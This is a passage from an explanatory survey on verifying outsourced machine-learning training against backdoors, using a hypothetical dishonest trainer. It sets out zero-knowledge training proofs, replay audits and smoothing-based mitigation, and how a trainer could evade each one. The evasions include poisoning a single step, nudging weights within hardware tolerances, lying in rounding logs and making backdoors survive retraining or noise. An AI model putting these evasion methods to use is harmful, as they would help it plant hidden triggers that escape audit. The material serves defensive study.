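| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10 million | About 15 minutes per update |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | Language models | Up to 13 billion, nearly all frozen | 2 to 4 minutes per update, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |

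The systems from 2023 and 2024 are outdated, but they show which steps use the most computing resources. Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which makes a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum of features, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about a second, and the same training in the arithmetic that the proof requires took 11.5 seconds. The proof took 518 seconds. Checks on the data took another 3,690 seconds, but the trainer could reuse them for other models. The verifier needed less than half a minute. An earlier attempt by other researchers to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

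Garg and colleagues got this far by treating rounding separately from ordinary arithmetic. For rounding they used a technique called MPC-in-the-head. The trainer simulates several parties who compute together on pieces of the data, and commits to what each party sees. The verifier then picks some parties at random and checks that their views are consistent.

At zkDL's speed, proving 10,000 updates with batches of 64 examples would take less than three hours. Kaizen's first version needed 22 minutes per update and a later version needed 882 seconds (about 15 minutes), according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At the later version's speed, proving 10,000 updates would take more than 100 days, although the final proof is only 1.63 MB and takes 0.13 seconds to check. The speeds of zkDL and Kaizen are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and Kaizen also compresses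 the whole run into one short proof.

Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, backward pass and update for language models with up to 13 billion weights. They avoid most of the work by using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each update in their tests used a single example. For the slowest model, 10,000 such updates would take about 29 days to prove, or 93 days if the trainer had to repeat all the commitments for each update. The proof also doesn't cover the training of the frozen weights. If Snoogle supplied a base model with a backdoor, an honest fine-tuning run could leave the backdoor in place.

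For some simple models, the trainer can avoid proving the training steps at all. A 2025 approach called optimum vicinity applies to models whose training loss is convex, such as logistic regression. With a standard penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, and the trainer proves only that the committed weights are close to it. The length of the gradient limits how far away they can be. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, then weights at which the gradient has length γ lie within γ/λ of the lowest point. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, the distance is at most 0.01. The trainer proves one calculation over the data set instead of thousands of steps, and its random choices can barely affect the result. The method doesn't carry over to deep networks because their loss has many low points.

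### Proving only the loss of the finished model

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, also reaches 13 billion weights, without freezing any of them, because it leaves out the training run. The trainer proves how well a committed language model predicts text that an auditor chooses. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The protocol works as follows:

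1. The auditor chooses the measure and the range of acceptable values. The trainer turns the architecture and the measure into a fixed set of constraints.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the loss, and commits to the values inside the network.
5. Working backwards from the reported loss, the trainer proves each layer's computation with sumchecks and lookups. Each layer's proof ends with a claim about that layer's input, which the proof for the layer below has to justify.
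6. The auditor checks that these claims link up and agree with the commitments, and that the loss is within the range.

Because the trainer commits before it sees the test, it can't tailor the weights to the test. The auditor could also use the protocol to compare the model's loss on texts about two groups of people, or to look for signs that the model has memorised a particular document.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. The auditor needs less than half a second to check a proof, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 MB. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time in those models, while the matrix products outside the attention mechanism take only four to six seconds. The trainer must also commit to the weights, which takes an additional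 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model, but has to be done only once.

These figures are estimates for a prototype processing a single sequence of 512 tokens, which is a small test of a language model. Liang and colleagues timed the individual operations on artificial data of the right dimensions, interpolated some of the figures for non-linear functions, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a trained model. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so the bank would have to use that copy or accept a small mismatch between it and the model in use.

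The proving time doesn't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover training. Their measurements suggest how long proving the training would take. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights on ten million tokens means processing about 20,000 sequences of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per sequence, proving the forward passes alone would take one GPU about 30 days, or about 8,000 years for a training run on a trillion tokens.

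The omission also removes the protection against backdoors. Like the protocols that certify a model's average accuracy, zkLLMPoT would accept a model with a signature check, because an auditor without the key will almost certainly choose sequences that don't trigger it. Snoogle can commit to the weights first, since the backdoor doesn't depend on which sequences the auditor picks. It could pass without following the declared training at all. To pass with Kaizen, it would have to prove the false claim that the declared updates produced the signature check.

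Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply similar proofs to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They also state that their proofs don't show that the model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

### Training together on private data

In all these systems the trainer holds the data. For a bank that can't show its records to Snoogle, Alam and Saalmann suggest two-party secure computation. This lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing but the agreed output. The bank would enter its records, the bank and Snoogle would carry out the declared training together, and the bank would receive the model.

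One common design splits every number into two random-looking shares. Working modulo 100, the bank could share the number 7 by sending Snoogle a random number, say 61, and keeping 46, since 61 + 46 = 107, which leaves 7. Snoogle learns nothing from 61 alone. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply x and y, the parties use shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, which they prepared earlier. They reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then compute shares of the answer from

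xy = c + db + ea + de.

Snoogle could still cheat by altering its shares. Protocols with "malicious" security prevent this by attaching secret check values to the shares, so that the bank notices a change and stops. Snoogle then can't depart from the agreed algorithm, for example to add a signature check. The parties can also produce the training randomness together by adding random numbers that each contributes. But as Alam and Saalmann point out, the protocol can't stop a party from entering false data, so if Snoogle contributes some of the training records, it can still poison them.

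This protection takes a lot of communication and computation. In the design just described, every multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, and the bank does about as much arithmetic as Snoogle. That defeats the purpose if the bank outsourced the training because it lacked computing power. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds that an outsider, such as a regulator, usually can't check the result afterwards the way it could check a short proof. The survey describes trusted hardware, which runs the training in an isolated part of a processor, as much faster. But the bank would then have to trust the manufacturer, and flaws in the hardware could undermine the guarantee.

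If Snoogle is willing to reveal its data and intermediate weights, the bank can repeat part of the training itself instead of relying on heavy cryptography.

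## Checking training by replaying part of it

Suppose Snoogle saves the model's weights at regular points during training, along with the settings and the order of the data. The bank, or an auditor it hires, can load one saved state, repeat the next few updates and compare the result with the next saved state. But an auditor who repeats only part of the run may miss the step where the backdoor was inserted.

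### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the first formal version of this idea. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done on other people's machines. The trainer records the weights every k steps, which examples were in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

The verifier starts with the initial weights. If the trainer says it drew them at random, they have to pass a statistical test for the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own. The verifier then loads the saved weights W_t, repeats k steps to obtain W′_{t+k}, and accepts the interval if

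‖W′_{t+k} − W_{t+k}‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for hardware noise. To save work, it repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, since Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain unusually big jumps.

They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this and described forgeries that took less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that those forgeries worked only when the verifier's settings were lax, but they also produced forgeries that took little work and succeeded across settings. They blamed the tolerance δ and the predictable choice of which updates to check. They believed that making the method provably robust would require a better theory of how deep networks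 train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as an open problem.

Even if proof-of-learning were unbroken, it was designed for a different problem from the bank's. It aims to make cheating take as much computation as honest training, but a trainer who wants a backdoor may be willing to do more computation than that.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers round the result of most operations on fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

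A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks with the same data order and random seed on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Runs on the same type matched exactly, while runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list other causes of differences between chips. For example, some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once instead of twice, and different chips' random number generators turn the same seed into different numbers.

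A verifier with different hardware therefore has to allow for some error, and a dishonest trainer can exploit it. Rounding errors point in all directions and tend to cancel out, but a trainer can push the weights slightly in the same direction in every interval. If training neither amplified nor shrank these changes, 1,000 deliberate pushes of size δ would add up to 1,000δ, compared with about 32δ for 1,000 random errors of the same size.

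In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trainer can achieve within such a tolerance. They picked 100 test cases that a model got right only narrowly, then altered the training to flip those answers while staying within a limit on the distance between weights. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the attack failed when the verifier compared weights after every step. It succeeded on 31% of cases when the verifier compared them every 400 steps, and on all cases when it compared them every 2,000. On ResNet-152, an image classifier, the attack succeeded 60% of the time even when the verifier compared weights after every step.

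### Making replays match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually erases the differences between their machines. Rounding fails to do this when their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each result near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. Copying the direction for other results can cause errors. If the trainer rounds 3.0001 down to 3, an auditor who has 2.9999 and also rounds down will get 2.

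With this method, training runs on the three types of GPU gave identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The method made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times slower. Its main drawback is the storage it needs. The compressed log for ResNet-50 takes 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes through the data. The auditor needs only about 25 of the hundreds of millions of entries logged in each step, but nobody can yet predict which.

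Exact matches make disputes easy to settle. Researchers call such schemes optimistic, because the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. A challenge works as follows:

1. The auditor repeats the entire training run. Both parties build a Merkle tree from hashes of their saved weights and compare the top values.
2. If these differ, they compare the values one level down and follow the earliest branch that disagrees, until they reach two consecutive checkpoints where they agree on the first but not the second. With 16,384 checkpoints this takes 14 rounds.
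3. A judge repeats only the training between those two checkpoints and sees who is wrong.

A trainer who refuses to reveal a value fails the audit. The client can hire several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose any cheating that changes the weights. But that auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the whole training run.

Snoogle could also lie in the rounding log. If it knows the auditor's hardware, it can find the results where the auditor will follow the log, and record whichever rounding suits it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every model Snoogle can reach comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than a different data order did. They leave open exactly what a trainer could achieve this way.

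Another approach is to fix the order of every operation on all hardware. RepOps, a software library described in *Verde* (2025), does this for common machine learning operations. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and released the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and expect the same result down to the last bit. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the steps among many auditors. If a run had 100,000 steps and each auditor checked one at random, any particular step would have about a 5% chance of remaining unchecked after 300,000 audits.

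Fixing the order of additions is slow. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that the OPEN-1B method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Their own method makes the order irrelevant for training that multiplies 4-bit numbers. Such numbers are small multiples of a shared unit. If the sizes of all the terms in a sum add up to less than 2^24 units, a standard 32-bit number can hold every partial sum exactly, so no rounding occurs in any order. In a training run with an 8-billion-weight model, 99.2% of the matrix-product results needed no more precision than this, and a slower exact method can handle the rest. Training states on AMD and NVIDIA chips stayed identical for 200 steps. In tests with larger inputs, the method added 12% to 61% to the time per step.

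### How many steps to replay

When replays match exactly, the verifier can treat any difference as an error, but it still has to decide how many steps to repeat. If it repeats each step with probability p, and the trainer has altered k steps, all of them escape with probability

(1 − p)^k.

For p = 1%:

| Altered steps | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
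| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The trainer must commit to its record before it learns which steps the verifier will repeat, and it must not be able to start over if the verifier picks an altered step. A trainer that altered 500 steps and could keep retrying would escape detection after about 150 attempts on average.

Sampling works well against a trainer that cheats to save money. To avoid 5% of the work in a run of 100,000 steps, it has to skip about 5,000 steps, so it will almost certainly be caught. A trainer planting a backdoor may need to alter far fewer steps. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing poisoned documents, and found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model or the data set.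 Donaghy and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to rely on probabilistic checks.

The chance of catching the trainer also depends on how it spreads the poisoned documents across training steps. If 500 poisoned documents go into 500 different steps, replaying a random 1% of the steps catches the trainer more than 99% of the time. If they all fit into one step's batch, the same check misses them 99% of the time.

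Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, tested what a single poisoned step can do. They gave four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights one fine-tuning step each, on a batch that included examples teaching the model to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. The table shows the average percentage of requests that each model then refused, with and without the trigger:

| Share of batch poisoned | Llama 3.2 1B | Falcon 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
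|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| 10% | 56.4 / 7.7 | 42.7 / 11.3 | 15.7 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 8.7 |
| 25% | 88.1 / 32.0 | 69.8 / 14.5 | 69.3 / 22.3 | 84.1 / 46.4 |
| 50% | 81.5 / 59.3 | 72.9 / 10.9 | 81.9 / 61.7 | 88.6 / 65.5 |

One step was enough to make the trigger work most of the time, although results varied a lot between runs. These backdoors are crude, since a user would soon notice a model that refuses a third of harmless requests without any trigger. A second attack, which taught the models to answer harmful requests, needed more poison. Where it worked best, it worked nearly as often without the trigger as with it, so it mostly weakened the model's safeguards in general.

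Besides poisoning the data, Snoogle could train a backdoored model separately and, in one step of the official run, replace the weights with that model's. Proof-of-learning checks the largest updates partly to catch jumps like this. A verifier that only repeated a random 1% of steps would miss the replacement 99% of the time, and it would have to repeat 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of catching it.

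### Recomputing only the last layers

Seddik and colleagues propose a check cheap enough to apply to every step. After each step, the trainer reports the batch, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint, freezes the earlier layers and updates only the final one, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. It accepts the step if

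‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε,

where both terms contain only the weights of the layers it recomputed. To set ε, the auditor repeats honest training several times and measures how much the results vary.

This shortcut loses no accuracy for a single step, because the auditor runs the whole model forward on the declared batch and the final layer's update doesn't depend on how the earlier layers change in the same step. Skipping the other layers' updates made the check up to three times faster than training. The error grew when the auditor checked several steps at once, because the earlier layers should have been changing too.

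When the trainer lied about the batch, the distance rose noticeably at 10% poisoning for three of the four models. For Llama it rose only at 50%, although 25% poisoning made the trigger work 88% of the time. Recomputing a few more layers improved detection. The check also caught trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

These experiments covered only small models, fine-tuning and poisoned data, and the trainer and auditor used identical hardware. More seriously, the test never compares the frozen layers, so Snoogle could carry out the declared step honestly, then change the weights of an early layer, and the final layer would still match.

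### Comparing gradients

OVIG, Su and colleagues' system, also allows for different results on different hardware, but it measures the difference more carefully than proof-of-learning does. The client first publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the random seeds. The trainer saves the training state every s steps and publishes a commitment to all the saved states. A committee of auditors then repeats some of the intervals between saved states, chosen using a public random value.

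For each selected interval, the committee has two versions of the final weights, its own and the trainer's. It computes the gradient at both on the same batch and measures the difference in each coordinate. It then compares the percentiles of these differences with limits set at three times the values measured in honest runs on ten types of GPU, to leave a safety margin. A full set of percentiles is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large change in a few coordinates.

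Before the safety factor was applied, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. In the intervals the committee checked, OVIG also caught every attempt to drop a tenth of the batch, reuse an old gradient, compute at lower precision or alter the data. Su and colleagues then repeated their attack on narrowly correct answers. On Qwen3-4B, the attack flipped 86 of the 100 answers without any check, but none when it had to stay within OVIG's limits, even with 2,000 steps between saved states.

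The OVIG paper estimates the added computation for a million-step run that trains 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. With s = 2,000, the run has 500 intervals, and a committee of five checks 25 of them, which adds 14.3% to the computation. If the trainer alters one interval, the committee has only a 5% chance of checking it, so OVIG also requires the trainer to pay a deposit, which the trainer loses if the committee finds a problem.

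The deposit deters a trainer only if cheating doesn't pay. Suppose that a successful backdoor is worth V to the trainer, and ignore any savings on training. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer, the formula that Su and colleagues give requires

0.045 × (payment + deposit) > 0.95 × V.

The payment and deposit together must exceed 21 times the value of the backdoor. If Snoogle could make £1 million by selling loan approvals, the two would have to total more than £21 million. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $493 for their example.

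They also limit their claims to deviations that show up in the gradients and assume that most of the committee is honest. The committee doesn't compare the two sets of trained weights directly. A signature check that stays inactive on ordinary inputs might leave the gradients on an ordinary batch almost unchanged, and their experiments did not include such a backdoor.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves the replay onto the trainer's machine. A protected program called an attestor runs alongside the training, records every update and repeats about 1% of them. The verifier checks the resulting certificate without repeating any training, and the trainer doesn't have to reveal its method.

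For each update:

1. The attestor records a hash of the batch, a short summary of the weights called a sketch, and a hash of the optimizer state, which contains the running averages that many training algorithms keep.
2. The trainer carries out the update, and the attestor records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
3. The attestor derives a random-looking number from these records, the previous record and a secret. If the number falls below 0.01, it challenges the update.
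4. In a challenge, it runs the declared update program from the same starting point. It compares the sketch, the optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key.

Changing or deleting a record would break every later link in this chain, and the key needed to sign a replacement no longer exists. The records also contain hashes of short stretches of the training text, so a verifier can check whether a particular document was used. The update program has a size limit, because a long enough program could contain undeclared training data.

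Saving all the weights after every update would be too slow, so the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix Q to get a sketch, then hashes the sketch. Suppose a row has three weights and Q is the single column (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Changing one weight by 1 changes the sketch by at least 0.48. To leave the sketch unchanged, a trainer has to alter at least two weights, for instance by adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If Q has l columns drawn at random, a change that doesn't affect the sketch must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it touches.

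Unlike the random vector in Freivalds' check, Q is fixed and appears in the certificate, so a trainer can look for changes that Q does not detect.

**The soundness theorem.** Liu and Sharma prove that if at least k updates are invalid, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε^k. Leaving out negligible terms, ε is the larger of

1 − p and 1 − p × g/N,

where p is the probability of a challenge, N is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change missed by the sketch can alter. The first expression covers changes that show up in the sketch or the optimizer state. With p = 1% it equals 0.99, which gives the same figures as ordinary sampling, including 0.7% for 500 invalid updates.

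The second expression covers changes that the sketch misses and that only comparing one random weight can catch. For a model with 2 billion weights and g = 100, the expression equals 1 − 5 × 10^−10. Even with 500 invalid updates, the theorem then allows an acceptance probability of 0.9999997, so it guarantees almost no protection. This is the worst case, in which the trainer alters very few weights. Training on different data normally changes most of the weights and would almost certainly change the sketch too.

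The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real sketches must allow for rounding, so Liu and Sharma also tested the sketch experimentally. They took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they report. In another test, they added, removed or replaced training text. Checking 1% of updates caught nearly every attempt large enough to poison a model, but they had spread the changes evenly over the run. If Snoogle put all its cheating into one update, the attestor would have a 1% chance of challenging it.

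The attestor adds little overhead, partly because it copies data while the GPUs are waiting for each other. For a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The verifier has to trust that the attestor ran correctly, even though Snoogle controls the computer it runs on, including the memory and storage. The proofs assume a cryptographic guarantee of this, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the attestor's execution. The fast version that Liu and Sharma measured relies instead on disguising the attestor's code so that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it, which they call an engineering assumption. To test it, they gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3, which failed to forge a certificate in eight hours, but they did not commission a professional security audit. The theorem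 therefore applies to a different version of the system from the one with the low overheads.

The verifier also has to count an abandoned run as a failure, so that Snoogle can't retry until it escapes a challenge. The verifier needs the complete starting state too, meaning the initial weights and optimizer settings. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer can't hide much in that state without inspection revealing it. The undetectability theorems give reason to doubt this assumption.

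If Snoogle refuses to keep records or run an attestor, the bank can still modify the finished model to try to disable any backdoor in it.

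## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The bank can put every model it receives through the same procedure, which disables a backdoor if there is one, without needing an inspection or a proof. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because the bank never finds out whether the model was backdoored. The method is like handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. This comparison comes from Or Zamir, who co-developed the 2022 backdoor constructions, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a formal theory.

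### Further training

Training the delivered model a little further on trusted data might break the backdoor by changing the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can prevent this. If the trainer builds the model so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero and further training leaves the weights unchanged.

Snoogle can give a network this property by combining three identical copies of it with a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The final unit is just as stable. It outputs 1 when more than 3/2 of the copies output 1, and while the copies agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. The tripled network computes the same function as the original, including the backdoor, and stays the same however long the bank trains it. The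 proof uses units that output exactly 0 or 1. A bank that found a gradient of zero for every loss would also have reason to be suspicious.

The signature backdoor usually survives further training even without this trick. Training examples don't carry valid signatures, so the signature check rejects them all. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, small changes to its weights don't alter the result, so their gradient is zero. In the random Fourier features network, retraining the output weights doesn't remove the backdoor, because the key reverses every feature whatever the weights are. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training that changes the random vectors.

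### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing leaves the model alone and changes how the bank uses it. The bank adds random noise to an application x, runs the model M, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. The smoothed model is

A(x) = the label y with the highest Pr[M(x + noise) = y],

where each coordinate of the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A backdoor typically makes the answer change abruptly between two similar inputs, and averaging over a neighbourhood smooths out such jumps.

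Suppose the most common label appears with probability p. By a 2019 theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which Alam and Saalmann present in their notes, A then gives the same label at every point within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches one half. The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two labels. If the boundary is at distance R from x, the noise stays on the right side of it with probability Φ(R/σ), and setting this equal to p gives the formula.

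The theorem holds for every model, so the bank doesn't have to trust Snoogle. But its guarantee covers only changes smaller than R, and Snoogle can design its backdoor to use larger ones. The key to the random Fourier features backdoor had a length of about 63 for an input with a million coordinates. To cover a change of that length, even with p = 0.99, the bank would need a σ of about 27. Each hidden unit multiplies the noise by a random vector with a million entries, so the angle inside its cosine would typically shift by about 27,000 turns. The model's answer would then barely depend on the application.

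More noise generally reduces accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if inputs are uniform over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error of a model that outputs a number between −1 and 1. Here d is the number of coordinates, and L limits how fast the true answer changes with the input. The researchers also point out that Snoogle can store its signature in an error-correcting code, so that the check can recover the signature after the bank adds noise. If Snoogle knows σ, it can add enough redundancy for the signature to survive the noise.

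Snoogle can also corrupt an entire neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose supplier keeps a secret whitelist of people whose returns the model always passes as honest. Suppose Snoogle's model approves a favoured customer's application and everything close to it. The noisy copies then all get the same wrong answer, so p is close to 1 and the radius is large. Real applications in this region can be so rare that the model's accuracy hardly changes.

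### Answering a fixed query through random ones

Oblivious defence avoids this problem by running the model on inputs that may be far from the one of interest. It relies on random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s in which the answer to any fixed question can be computed from the answers to random questions of the same kind.

Suppose the right answers follow the rule f(x) = 3x + 2 modulo 7, meaning the remainder when 3x + 2 is divided by 7. The bank knows that the rule is linear but doesn't know the numbers 3 and 2. Snoogle's model is right everywhere except at x = 4, where it gives 5 instead of 0.

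To find f(4), the bank picks a random step b and asks about 4 + b and 4 + 2b. If b = 2, these are 6 and 8, and 8 is the same as 1 modulo 7. The model answers 6 and 5, both correct. A linear function changes by the same amount at every step, so the bank can extrapolate back to 4:

f(4) = 2 × f(6) − f(1) = 2 × 6 − 5 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7.

Every step b from 1 to 6 gives the right answer, because neither query is 4. Only b = 0 fails, so the method is right six times out of seven, and a majority vote over several attempts makes an error unlikely. If Snoogle also corrupted 6, the steps b = 1 and b = 2 would fail too, but the other four of the seven steps would still give the right answer, so a majority vote over enough attempts would still work.

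The method works because each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the seven numbers. A model that is right on most inputs is therefore probably right on each query, even if Snoogle chose the input that the bank cares about.

The same method recovers polynomials with many variables. In Alam and Saalmann's version for polynomials of degree d, the bank draws a random line through the input and queries the model at d + 1 other points on it. Along the line, the polynomial depends on only one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine its value at the input. If the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all the answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. The model can be wrong on up to one input in six for a linear function, or one in twelve for a polynomial of degree 3.

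### A definition of secure mitigation

Real data are noisier than arithmetic modulo 7, and an application may have no single right answer to recover. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore require something else, that the cleaned model should not depend on what Snoogle did. Their mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw labelled examples from the data distribution D. It is secure if there is a distribution of clean models, fixed by D alone, such that for every suspect model with average error at most ε₀:

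- **Security.** The mitigator's output has almost the same distribution as a model drawn from the clean distribution.
- **Accuracy.** Except with negligible probability, the output has average error at most ε₁.

In the main theorem, "almost the same" means that the statistical distance is negligible. The clean distribution could be, for instance, the distribution of models the bank would get by training honestly itself. Snoogle could still exploit mistakes that a clean model happens to make, but it could not have planted them.

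A mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training, since otherwise the bank could discard Snoogle's model and train a new one. It can do so because the bank can query the suspect model on any input and get mostly correct answers. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local one produces only the clean answer to a single input and may use far fewer resources.

The bank can check the requirement on ε₀ with an ordinary accuracy test. Average accuracy is all the bank needs to know about the model here, although certifying it by questioning the trainer could not exclude a backdoor. The definition also requires D to belong to a family with a suitable structure. The bank usually has to assume that it does, and the assumption has to be true, so Snoogle must not control D.

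### Functions that the theorems cover

The main theorem applies when the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings and the labels are close to a function whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ. The mitigator runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list the model's large coefficients, then estimates those coefficients from its own labelled examples and adds up the corresponding parities. The model answers the algorithm's queries, as the prover did in the PAC verification protocol for Fourier-sparse functions.

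Snoogle can influence only the list, and a sufficiently accurate model gives it almost no way to do so. If both the suspect model and the true function have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. A true coefficient of size τ or more therefore appears in the model with size at least 2τ/3, and a true zero appears with size at most τ/3. The mitigator keeps coefficients above a cut-off between these values, so it almost certainly gets the same list from every sufficiently accurate model.

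For a yes-or-no classifier, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about 7 errors per 100,000 inputs when τ = 0.1. The method would not work with a much looser requirement, such as a mean squared error of τ², because Snoogle could then leave out one coefficient of size τ, and its choice of which one to omit would carry over into the cleaned model.

The theorem covers decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of n. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some functions in this class, even simple ones, from random examples alone. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, so for this class cleaning a suspect model takes less computation than training a new one by the best known method.

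Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give local mitigators for numerical predictions that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, with inputs distributed uniformly over an n-dimensional convex region. The method for arithmetic modulo 7 doesn't carry over directly, because evenly spaced points may leave the region or fall too often where Snoogle has corrupted the model. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point has only a 2^−100 chance of being within half the radius of the centre. The mitigator therefore picks one point uniformly from the region and draws a line to it from the input of interest. It then picks a second point further along that line, at a distance that makes this point uniform too. It extrapolates from the model's answers at the two points to estimate the answer at the input of interest, repeats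 this with new lines and takes the median.

For a linear function, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the basic version needs no labelled examples. But both points tend to be far from the input of interest and close to each other, so extrapolation multiplies small errors by about n. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires at least 99% of the true labels to be within δ/(20n) of a linear function, and at least 99% of the model's predictions to be within δ/(20n) of the labels. Suppose a bank values houses from 100 features and wants every answer to be within £10,000. It would need a linear formula and a model that are each within £5 of the true price for at least 99% of houses.

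Within the final margin, Snoogle can control the answer completely. If the labels contain only ordinary random noise, a refined mitigator uses some labelled examples to remove any consistent bias. Snoogle can then make the answers more variable but can't push them in one direction on average.

For polynomials of degree d, the errors may grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the bank wants the true value and can only query the model. For example, when d is even and n is large, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball but is close to zero almost everywhere else in it. A model that always outputs 0 would look accurate whether the true function was this polynomial or zero, so the bank can't learn the value at the centre from the model's answers.

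### Judging one input at run time

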